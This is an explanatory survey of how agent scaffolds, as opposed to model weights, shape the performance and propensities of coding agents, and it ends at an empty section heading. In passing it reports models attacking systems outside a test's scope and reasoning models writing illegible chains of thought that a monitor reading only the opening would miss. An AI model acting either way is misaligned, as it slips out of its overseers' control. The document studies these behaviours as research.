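# Whether the science of trained models predicts the behaviour of AI agent systems

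## Models, scaffolds and the predictions at issue

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works on a task over many steps, acting on files, websites or other software between steps. The best-documented agents are coding agents, which write and repair computer programs. Every agent consists of the model, which is a trained neural network, and a layer of ordinary software that assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in its output and ends the run. Engineers call this layer the scaffold or the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, treats the two words as near-synonyms.

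Researchers have learned a good deal about how training shapes the model. But as Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, developers can change a scaffold between releases or between runs without any retraining. This leaves open how much of an agent's performance and conduct follows from facts about its model. Stating that question precisely requires some vocabulary.

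### The model

A language model is a fixed function. Software first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. The function then gives a probability for every token that might come next:

$$p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Here the $x$'s are tokens and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training sets inside the network. To produce a reply, software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and calls the function again. The weights normally stay fixed during use, and the model keeps no record of earlier calls. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software around it sends the earlier messages again with each new request, as the 2025 blog post *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents* explains. The text that goes into one call is called the context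 window and has a maximum length. Anything the model uses on that call must be either in that text or in the weights.

Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm works through a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that comes next in the text. Post-training then adjusts these weights on much less data so that the model answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, has the model attempt tasks repeatedly and makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

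A small amount of post-training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) followed OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, through its training. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the model spoke of itself as an AI only when a story called for it. It began to do so outside stories after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good replies, with 0.65 billion tokens, about a six-thousandth as much text.

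### One run of an agent

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a run that starts with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" (a code file). Before the loop begins with the first call to the model, the scaffold builds a context containing standing instructions called the system prompt, a description of each tool the model may request, any project notes kept for the agent, and the user's request.

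1. The model's output is a request to run the project's tests. The scaffold runs the command and adds both the request and the result, three failures, to the context.
2. The output of the next call asks for the contents of `auth.ts` and of the file that tests it. The scaffold reads both from disk and adds them.
3. The model produces an edit to `auth.ts` and a second request to run the tests. The scaffold changes the file, runs the tests and adds the result: all three pass.
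4. The last output is a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool request in it. On that signal the scaffold ends the loop and passes the sentence to the user.

The model produced text four times, and the scaffold parsed that text and carried out every action on the repository. At each call the scaffold sent the model all the text accumulated so far. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same practice in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. A developer can also cap the number of turns. With a cap of two, Anthropic's example would have stopped before the edit, so the same model would have fixed nothing.

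By the fourth call the context still holds the old version of `auth.ts` and the report of three failures, both out of date. *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents*, based on one developer's experience, reports that such leftovers use up space and confuse the model. A harder problem is that in long runs the text eventually reaches the length limit. Scaffolds then *compact* it by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold inserts again on every request.

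The loop has a simple mathematical form. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, writes the agent as a policy $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)$. At step $k$ the model with weights $\theta$ produces an action $a_k$ given the history $h_k$ of everything done and observed so far; the environment returns an observation $o_k$, which joins the history; and the run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a maximum number of steps. That version passes the full history to the model. Real scaffolds select, shorten and add, and Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, accordingly treat the context as the output of an assembly function $A$. Combining the two gives

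$$a_k \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid A(h_k, \text{instructions}, \text{tools}, \text{memory}, \dots)).$$

Training settles $\theta$, and whoever builds the scaffold settles $A$. One view of scaffolds is that they act on the model only through $A$.

### The parts of a scaffold

A scaffold can be very small. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch* (Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues), from the makers of the early coding agent SWE-agent, presents the loop in about a dozen lines of pseudocode and a working program in some 60 lines. By contrast, Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 separate tools in Claude Code. Researchers divide scaffolds into different numbers of components (eight for Gertler and colleagues, seven for Barbaste and colleagues, six for Guo and colleagues), but most of the following parts recur.

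| Part | What it does | In a bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Opens every call with standing instructions | Describes the agent's role, how to use each tool and what is off limits |
| Tools | Offer actions that the model can request and the scaffold carries out | Run a command, read a file, edit a file |
| Retrieval | Finds outside material and puts it into the context | Search the repository for a function's name |
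| Memory | Keeps information from one session to the next | A file of project conventions |
| Compaction | Replaces old text with a summary | Old test reports shrink to a line |
| Subagents | Run part of the task in a separate context and return only the result | One subagent runs the tests and reports the relevant error |
| Sampling and voting | Set how randomly software draws tokens, or run a task several times and choose among the results | Write five fixes and keep the one that passes most tests |
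| Stopping rules | End the run | No tool request in the output, or a limit on turns or money |

The eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined retrieve code by searching for matching text and file names. None of them compares numerical representations of meaning, the method many people associate with retrieval. Production scaffolds also include controls on what the agent may do. Gertler and colleagues distinguish the sandbox, which sets the technical boundary around the agent's actions, from permissions, which determine what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking. Permissions matter because an agent can delete the user's work without leaving the sandbox.

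The line between model and scaffold is not always clear. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts sampling settings and the choice of model as part of the harness, which would leave nothing to compare the scaffold with. Gertler and colleagues keep the weights outside the harness but note that companies post-train models with particular harnesses. Training with one scaffold can therefore shape a model's weights, and moving the model to a different scaffold also takes it out of the setting it was trained in.

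### What the study of weights predicts

Weight-level science is research that explains or predicts behaviour from a model's training, architecture and internal workings. It includes the study of the computations inside the network (interpretability) and the study of when behaviours appear during training (training dynamics, as in the work on OLMo 2). Its best-known quantitative success is the scaling law for test loss.

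Test loss measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data. It is the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the tokens that actually came next, so a model that gave each of them a high probability has a low loss. When developers train models of increasing size with a sensible balance between model size and amount of text, the loss falls along a smooth curve that a power law describes well:

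$$L(C) \approx L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

$C$ is the computation used in training, $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. If $b$ were 0.05, ten times the computation would multiply the part of the loss above $L_\infty$ by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. A laboratory can fit the curve with little computation and use it to estimate a large model's loss before training the model.

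Even without a scaffold, a model's loss doesn't directly measure anything a user cares about. Guo and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model family of 2024. Going from the 70-billion-parameter version to the 405-billion one raised training time from 7.0 million to 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. It added 2.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The survey attributes such small gains partly to models already scoring near the top of common tests. The formula predicts loss, so predicting a test score takes a further step, and predicting whether an agent can repair a repository takes another.

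### Three things to predict

The simplest thing to predict about an agent system is its absolute score, usually the share of tasks it completes. On SWE-bench, the tasks are real problem reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a different unit. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human working time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses a stated rate, usually 50%. That length is the agent's *time horizon*. A two-hour horizon at the 50% rate means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent may finish in ten minutes. The agents in these tests have scaffolds, so a time horizon measures the model and scaffold together, even when a chart lists it under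 the model's name.

A score also depends on *elicitation*, the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and scaffolds to get a model to show what it can do. The introductory site AISafety.info argues that safety evaluations need a lot of elicitation, because users will build their own scaffolds once a model is on the market. Success at a task shows that the system can do it, but failure may only be due to weak elicitation. Gertler and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Mobile, a test of 50 coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one task (2%) in one scaffold and six (12%) in another. The comparison did not hold computation equal, but a single forecast for "the model" could not have matched both scores.

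Many decisions need only an order. A company choosing between models wants to know which will do best, and may not care whether the winner solves 40% or 60% of its tasks. The usual summary of agreement between two orderings is a *rank correlation*, which runs from 1 (the same order) through about 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Spearman's version, for $n$ systems without ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

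where $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s two ranks. Suppose four models finish in the order A, B, C, D on question-answering tests and B, A, C, D as agents. The squared differences add up to 2, and $\rho$ is 0.8. If a scaffold doubled every model's score, the rank correlation would stay at 1 and every forecast of the absolute score would be wrong. SWE-bench's organisers run a leaderboard called Bash Only, on which every model works in the same minimal scaffold, to make models easier to compare. The resulting order holds for that scaffold. Whether it holds in others is an empirical matter, and Gertler and colleagues cite work in which a change of scaffold reversed the ranking of models.

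Other predictions concern propensities, which are what a system tends to do when it has a choice, as distinct from what it is able to do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measures four: bias, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), truthfulness and over-refusal. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) covers 24 traits. It asks a model at least 100 test questions per trait, and a second model discards answers that carry no evidence about the trait and grades the rest from 0 to 100. Elicitation needs more care for propensities than for capabilities, because an evaluator who pushes a model towards a behaviour is no longer measuring how often it occurs unprompted. The setting also affects the measurement. Gertler and colleagues relay a preliminary result from OpenAI, based on a single evaluation, on how often its models attacked computer systems outside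 the scope of a test. The measured propensity could fall more than 100-fold under the scaffold and system prompt of a released product, compared with a research set-up.

Let $Y(M, S)$ be whatever an evaluator measures when model $M$ runs in scaffold $S$ on a given set of tasks. Weight-level science gives us facts about $M$. For absolute scores, the question is how accurately someone can forecast $Y(M, S)$ from those facts without knowing $S$. For ranks, the question is whether models keep their order as $S$ changes, and whether that order matches their order on tests without a scaffold. For propensities, the question is whether the rate at which $M$ does something in a plain conversation predicts the rate at which it does so with tools, a long history and a different system prompt.

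## The argument that a scaffold acts only through the context window

Forecasting $Y(M, S)$ from facts about the model would be much easier if a scaffold could only choose what the model reads. A short argument for that view is correct under its assumptions. Some people draw a much stronger conclusion from it than others do, and the stronger conclusion doesn't follow.

### The argument step by step

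Let $c_t$ be the context on call $t$, $y_t$ the output that software samples, and $e_t$ what the environment returns (a test report, say). The scaffold builds the next context from these by some rule $S$:

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = S(c_t, y_t, e_t)$$

The weights $\theta$ have no subscript $t$ because nothing in the loop changes them. Let $q$ be the probability of an observation given everything that came before it. A whole run of $T$ calls then has the probability

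$$P_S(y_1, e_1, \dots, y_T, e_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\; q(e_t \mid y_1, e_1, \dots, y_t)$$

Now put a different scaffold $S'$ around the same model, so that the same run passes through contexts $c'_t$. If each action has the same effect under both scaffolds, the $q$ terms cancel and the two probabilities stand in the ratio

$$\frac{P_S}{P_{S'}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)}{p_\theta(y_t \mid c'_t)}$$

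A factor equals 1 wherever the two contexts are identical. The scaffolds can therefore change a run's probability only at the calls where they give the model different text. In the `auth.ts` example, a scaffold that deleted the outdated report of three failures just before the fourth call would differ from Anthropic's only at that call.

The derivation assumes that the scaffold uses every output as sampled. A scaffold that votes among several outputs, rejects some with verification code, or updates the weights does more than choose contexts.

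The weak conclusion of this argument is that the weights fix the model's response to every possible context, so a scaffold can only select among responses that training has already settled. This is true almost by definition, since the model is a fixed function. The strong conclusion is that a scaffold cannot draw out a capability the model lacks. This requires a further premise about what it means for a model to lack a capability, and the obvious candidates for that premise fail.

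On a literal reading a model lacks nothing. The last step of the network gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens, any text at all has some chance of coming out, including a correct proof of an open conjecture. One could instead ask which outputs some context makes likely. Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics concerned with steering systems, calls the states that some input can bring about the *reachable set*. For a language model and a probability threshold $r$ the equivalent would be

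$$R_\theta(r) = \{\, y : p_\theta(y \mid c) \ge r \text{ for some context } c \text{ that fits the window} \,\}$$

But a context can contain the answer and an instruction to copy it, which a competent model will usually follow. Nearly every short text is therefore in the set, even for a high $r$. The strong conclusion is meaningful only if it restricts where the context comes from. The scaffold must assemble the context from the task, the model's earlier outputs and the environment's responses, using a reasonable amount of resources and without having the answer beforehand.

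### The exchange on LessWrong

A version of the strong conclusion with a limit on cost appears in the comments under *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the forum LessWrong. Gillen had retracted his earlier belief that a language model with a little fine-tuning could do useful research and remain a harmless tool. He now thought that research ability requires goal-directedness, by which he meant choosing actions based on some internal prediction of their consequences. One commenter replied that people could probably extract a great deal of human-level safety research from scaffolds such as the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI program that has a language model carry out a research project and write the paper. The commenter was writing at the time of Claude 3.5, which they found decent at combining ideas from two or three papers.

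Another participant was unimpressed by the AI Scientist's output and gave a general reason. They argued that a model's samples vary in quality according to a base distribution, and that having the model check and revise its own work is a sophisticated form of resampling, which stops an early mistake from spoiling everything after it. The commenter compared this with drawing $n$ answers and keeping the best, where the average quality of the best answer rises only logarithmically with $n$. They concluded that a scaffold can bring out only abilities that the model already has "in some strong sense", and that closing a large gap would take either a shifted base distribution or an amount of scaffolding that a complexity theorist would call unreasonable.

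The arithmetic supports the comparison. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 samples is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. Each tenfold increase in the number of samples improves the best result by less than the one before. The exception for unreasonable amounts also makes the claim depend on what the attempts cost. A model that produces a sound result once in a million attempts has the capability for anyone who can pay for a million attempts and recognise the sound result.

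The commenter who had brought up the AI Scientist replied that chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, is known to increase what can be computed by transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The commenter also expected the AI Scientist to do noticeably worse without its literature search, and better if it could retrieve whole paragraphs from papers.

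The defender of the strong claim conceded both points but called each gain a "one-time trick". The commenter already counted chain of thought as part of the base distribution, since nearly every scaffold uses it. Retrieval supplies work that humans have already done. In the extreme case, one could prompt a model with a complete solution to AI alignment and then ask it for a solution, but nearly all the thinking would have happened before the prompt. The commenter argued that good research depends on choosing promising hypotheses and working out what results mean, skills that papers rarely describe well and a scaffold can't supply.

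The reply was that most research improves on existing work or combines existing ideas, often in ways that look obvious afterwards. An agent that searches the literature faster and more cheaply than any human might make up for poorer taste, at least where experiments are quick and a rough measure of success exists.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much of research is recombination, and neither measures it in this exchange. The distinction between one-time and recurring gains matters for predicting whether better scaffolds alone will get a weak model to original science. But an evaluator who wants to know what an agent can do this year has to count the gain either way.

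Sakana AI later graded papers that the AI Scientist had written with different underlying models and found that quality rose as the models improved, which fits the emphasis on the base distribution. The company used its own automated reviewer, though it reports that the reviewer's scores match human judgements. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) report that one of the system's manuscripts earned high scores in peer review for a conference workshop, and they note that workshops set a substantially lower bar for acceptance than the conferences themselves. A model in a scaffold can evidently do better than the sceptic's impression of the early output suggested, but one manuscript's good score is little evidence of the quality of a typical one.

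### What the theorems establish

The objection from chain of thought rests on mathematical results about what transformers can compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed depth of computation before each token. Writing out intermediate steps removes that limit. One example is deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. For 1011, a model can write the running answers 1, 1, 0, 1 (1 for odd, 0 for even), and each step needs only the previous answer and the next bit. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 proof by Hahn that an idealised transformer can't solve this problem without such steps.

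Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much computational power intermediate steps add. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result. If the numbers inside the network have logarithmic precision, which means that doubling the length of the input adds only a constant number of bits to each, then transformers that may write a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve every problem in the class P and none outside it. P contains the yes-or-no questions that an ordinary computer can settle in polynomial time. The theorem shows that some setting of the weights solves each problem in P, but not whether training ever finds that setting.

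Qiu and colleagues removed the need for a new network per problem. They constructed one finite transformer $\Gamma$ such that for every computable function $\varphi$ there is a prompt $\pi_\varphi$ with

$$\text{readout}\big(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot \text{tokenize}(x))\big) = \varphi(x)$$

for every input $x$. Here tokenize and readout are simple translations between bits and the network's symbols, and they are the same for all functions. The prompt contains a program for an imaginary machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions move a tape head left or right, write a bit, jump to another instruction if the current bit is 0 (or if it is 1), and halt. For example, five instructions flip a bit:

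1. If the bit is 0, jump to instruction 4.
2. Write 0.
3. Halt.
4. Write 1.
5. Halt.

The network executes such programs one step at a time and records each step in its chain of thought, from which it can recover the machine's state. A function that can be computed in $t$ steps on a conventional machine needs on the order of $t \log t$ steps of text.

The construction depends on conditions that no product meets. Qiu and colleagues designed $\Gamma$ for this purpose rather than training it. Its arithmetic is exact, it always emits the most probable token, and its text can grow without limit. Its attention puts all its weight on the best-matching tokens, whereas real networks spread the weight out.

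A real, trained model, however, has a limited context length. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic language model with a bounded context is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens allow $10^{500{,}000}$ full contexts, but this number is still finite, so a run that goes on long enough must return to an earlier context and then repeat itself forever.

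Without changing the weights of Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, Schuurmans gave the model prompts and an external memory it could read and write, and showed that the combination exactly simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) points out that the result is weaker because ordinary pattern-matching code has to manage the traffic between model and memory. It also argues that universality doesn't require external memory, because a model that keeps reading its own output is already universal.

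Read literally, the strong conclusion is false, because a scaffold that only adds memory lets a model with a bounded context compute things it could not compute alone. The theorems also undercut the phrase "one-time trick". The defender of the strong claim was unsure whether more than a linear number of reasoning steps would bring further benefit, but in theory it does. A conventional computer can simulate $n$ steps of a logarithmic-precision transformer in roughly $n^2$ operations, so a function that needs $n^3$ operations cannot be computed in $n$ steps, while $\Gamma$ computes it in about $n^3 \log n$ steps. The practical obstacle the commenter named was the length of the context window, which a memory outside the window relieves.

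But the theorems give little reason to hope that a scaffold will turn a mediocre model into a good scientist. Schuurmans's machine has 15 states and 2 symbols, so the model only has to look up one of about 30 rules at each step. Any scaffold with a tool that runs code is already universal, whichever model it uses. In the construction by Qiu and colleagues, the prompt is the algorithm, so whoever writes it must already know the algorithm. The theorems prove that a suitable context exists, but the dispute on LessWrong was about finding one, and there the example of the prompt that already contains the solution still applies.

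### Why fixed weights predict so little

The universal transformer also shows how little the weak conclusion helps a forecaster. People chose every weight of $\Gamma$, yet no one can predict what it will do without knowing the prompt. Even with the weights and the prompt, a forecaster can in general only run $\Gamma$ and observe its output. $\Gamma$ can run any program, so a general method for deciding whether its output ever ends would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved cannot be done.

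Trained models are better behaved than that, and researchers predict a good deal about them by measuring their responses to some contexts and expecting similar responses to similar ones. The scaling law for test loss works this way, but it forecasts an average over text resembling the training data, and an average can hide large errors on rare kinds of text. An agent sends its model long, tool-generated histories on most calls. If such histories made up one ten-thousandth of the test text, the loss on them could be one unit higher than expected and the average would rise by only 0.0001.

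Small errors then compound over a run. Suppose a task takes 100 calls and a single bad output ruins it. A model that gets 99% of its calls right will finish about 37% of such tasks, and one that gets 98% right will finish about 13%. Real agents can recover from many mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but they show how precisely one would have to know $p_\theta$ on the relevant contexts to predict the result of a long run.

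There is some direct evidence that models behave differently far into a long text. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, scored the legibility of reasoning from a range of models, with at least 198 samples from each. Every reasoning model except Claude sometimes wrote illegible reasoning and then returned to legible text for the answer. The beginning of the reasoning was usually very legible and later portions were much more likely to be illegible, so a researcher who examined only the opening of each chain would have missed the behaviour. Larger models were about as prone to it as smaller ones.

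The post's author thinks reinforcement learning is the likely cause, because DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, almost never writes illegible text. The comparison is suggestive, but it concerns position within the model's own reasoning, which is related to context length without being the same thing. It also doesn't show whether tool outputs of equal length would have a similar effect.

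A commenter on Gillen's post gave a reason to expect surprises of this kind. Training that rewards only single short predictions never directly teaches a model to sustain a long chain of thought, so its behaviour over long chains is a by-product. The commenter thought the resulting weakness at long chains was the central safety property people were relying on. If so, reinforcement learning on long tasks removes that property, and studies of a model before such training are a poor guide to the model afterwards.

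The scaffold affects how long and how strange the contexts become. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) compares several ways of keeping a long session within the window, each of which is a different rule $S$. Dropping the oldest text takes little computation, but it can remove the tool call that defined a variable the agent is still using. Compaction, in which a model writes a summary of the session, usually begins when the window is 70% to 90% full. Part of the next context is then a sample from a model, and anything invented in the summary becomes a premise of every later call. Context-Folding changes the weights as well as the context, because it trains the model to open a side branch for a demanding subtask and bring back only a message. This kept the main thread near 8,000 tokens while the agent processed more than 100,000.

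Semenov and Dorofeev instead have the agent label stretches of its work as exploration or action as it goes. When the text grows too long, a program that uses no model deletes the oldest finished actions from it first, because their effects are already in the files. The program keeps each exploration as long as an action that relied on it remains, and it never deletes the user's messages. In their test, a single session worked through 89 tasks and 80 million tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with a fresh session for each task.

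This is one session from a first release, with larger evaluations promised. The work also starts from the premise that models attend less well and make more things up in long contexts, and a comparison with fresh sessions cannot show how badly the same model would have done with its whole history in view. The session does suggest that a longer piece of work need not produce longer contexts. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how the model deteriorates with context length would need to know the scaffold's deletion rule to predict performance on task 89.

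The same gap affects predictions of propensities. Another commenter on Gillen's post distinguished a system that pursues one goal in every context from a system that can pursue goals competently but takes them from its context. A system with fixed weights could be either kind. If an agent is the second kind, whoever writes the context sets its goal. The commenter who had championed the AI Scientist would have located its goal-directedness in the system prompt, which anyone can read.

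Gillen thought such an arrangement would not last. A person who ignores free money on Tuesdays will be annoyed on Wednesday and try to change, and he expected competent long-term research to put the same pressure on an AI system, both in training and in use. His argument concerns systems more capable than those of the time, so the behaviour of current agents can't settle it. It still matters for how to study them, because a system whose goals had begun to become fixed across contexts would look the same as a context-dependent one to anyone who tested it in only one scaffold.

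## What a scaffold does outside the context window

The argument that a scaffold acts only through the context window assumes that the agent runs on one fixed network, that its outputs are used as sampled, and that actions have the same effects under every scaffold. Many working agents violate all three assumptions. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds using data from a public leaderboard. They count calls to other models, best-of-k sampling and majority voting among a scaffold's ordinary functions, but their data were too coarse to separate the contribution of each.

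### Choosing among several outputs

Because sampling is random, a scaffold can send the same context several times, receive different attempts and choose one to hand in. Suppose each attempt solves the task with probability $p = 0.3$, independently of the others, and the scaffold has a checker that never errs. It fails only if all $N$ attempts fail, so with eight attempts it succeeds with probability

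$$1-(1-p)^N = 1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

The model read the same text all eight times and its weights did not change.

A scaffold without a checker can take a vote, but that does not help here. If nine attempts each have a 0.3 chance of being right, the chance that at least five are right is about 0.10, and adding voters lowers it further. Voting can still work when the wrong attempts are spread over many different answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that a correct answer that comes up less than half the time can still be the most common one. If no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a correct answer with a 0.3 chance is enough to win a large vote. Voting finds the model's most probable answer, so it helps on questions where that answer is right.

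These figures assume that every task is equally hard for the model. If it instead solves half the tasks 60% of the time and the other half never, its average is still 0.3, but eight attempts and a perfect checker reach only 0.50. Real models are closer to this second case. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed published samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 128 competition mathematics problems. The model solved the average problem 27% of the time, which would give 96% at ten attempts if all problems were equally hard. Using the measured success rate for each problem gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. With many more samples, at least one was correct on 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%.

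Checkers also make mistakes. Let $\tau$ be the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability $a = \tau p$, and it is accepted at all with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. If the scaffold picks at random among the accepted attempts and hands in nothing when there are none, Iyengar shows that it succeeds with probability

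$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Take $p = 0.3$ again, with a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Eight attempts now give a success rate of 0.77, and no number of attempts gives more than $a/s$, about 0.79. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already shown that wrongly accepted answers limit how much resampling can help. On two sets of small programming problems with thin tests, it found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, because beyond that the harm from accepting wrong answers outweighed the gains.

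The error rate $f$ depends on the model as well as on the checker. Iyengar found that, across 17 models on the HumanEval programming problems, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is probably because a stronger model's wrong programs are more often nearly right. A developer who measures a test suite's reliability with one model cannot assume it will be as reliable with another.

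Many scaffolds use language models as judges where no tests exist, but asking more judges can help only a little. In one mathematics data set, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance of correct answers by a factor of 1.026 and of wrong answers by 1.052, and the success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 points at 64 attempts. Iyengar shows more generally that with many attempts, extra calls raise the maximum success rate only if they increase acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than acceptance of wrong ones.

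A checker can make an agent worse. On 492 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a language-model checker that discarded doubtful patches after a single run lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%. It rejected some correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent's scaffold can select among attempts. The scaffold can choose among complete runs, which requires $n$ full runs, or it can sample several candidate next actions and execute only the one a verifier prefers. The second method can save money by checking only the steps where the choice matters most. It also affects the rest of the run, because the chosen action and its result enter every later context. Both methods work only if the scaffold can discard attempts. It can do this for a code repair by running each attempt in its own copy of the repository,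 but not for sending an email, because each attempt sends another one.

### Work done by ordinary code

If a user asks for 48,271 × 90,817, a model with a code tool can write a one-line program, which the scaffold runs to get 4,383,827,407. The network produces the decision to calculate and the text of the program, but an interpreter does the multiplication. The scaffold could save the result to a file without the model reading it. In the equation for a whole run, the $q$ terms are the probabilities of what the environment returns. They differ between a scaffold with this tool and one without it, so they no longer cancel.

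The same division of labour works for search, compilers, tests and bookkeeping. Anthropic recommends code for loops, conditions and data transformations, partly because each conventional tool call needs another full pass through the model and leaves its intermediate result in the context. In *Don't Let the Model Read the File*, the developer James Phoenix describes an agent that looks for recurring errors in another agent's transcript, which can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. The transcript stays on disk, and the model requests searches and slices of it. Every tool cuts its reply to about six kilobytes. The model can also hand part of the file to a copy of itself, which returns a list of error types with evidence and counts. A Python program then merges the lists and adds up the totals.

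Phoenix tested the agent on 50,000 lines in which he had planted known numbers of five kinds of error. The agent found real problems, such as edits to files that the other agent had never read. But it reported one kind of error 16 times when he had planted it 11 times, because the model also counted hits in search previews from sections it had already handed to a copy. Python added the counts correctly, but the counts themselves were wrong. Two copies also gave the same error different names, so the program failed to merge them. Moving a computation into code prevents the model from making mistakes in that computation, but the model can still supply the wrong inputs. Phoenix's remedy is to have Python do the counting too, and to let the model only label and explain.

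Code can also take over a decision that the model makes badly. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model and changed its scaffold as training went on. Late in training, the model ran fewer tests before submitting its repairs, although it had testing tools and the scaffold put reminders to use them in its context. A stronger model that was revising the scaffold then changed the tool that prepares repairs for submission so that it ran the related tests automatically. Training with this and the other late scaffold changes raised scores by 2.0 to 4.6 points on three benchmarks, compared with training on the earlier scaffold. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the testing change.

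Some code runs after the model produces output and limits what that output can do. Parsers reject malformed requests, and permission rules like those in Anthropic's *Tools reference* block others or hold them until the user agrees. Phoenix also used code to limit how many times the agent may copy itself, because he regards anything that appears only in a prompt as a preference.

### Calls to other models

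A scaffold can send planning to one model, code-writing to another and checking to a third. Guo and colleagues therefore represent the model part of an agent as a set of networks with different abilities, costs and context limits. The context argument still holds for each call to a given network, but the weights now vary from call to call, depending on which network the scaffold selects.

A second model adds most when it succeeds where the first fails. If models failed independently, two mediocre ones would each solve many problems the other missed. In practice, they often fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual mathematics problems, and 38 of the 128 problems were ones that both models solved less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 expected if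 their failures were independent. Complete agents also tend to fail on the same tasks. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were solved by none of 175 submitted systems, and 67 were solved by fewer than 5% of them.

Shared errors do the most damage to votes between models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more strongly between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. A scaffold that draws on several leading models therefore gets less variety than it would if their errors were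 independent. With a reliable checker to pick out correct answers, a user could still score up to 98.4%.

### Changing the network while it is in use

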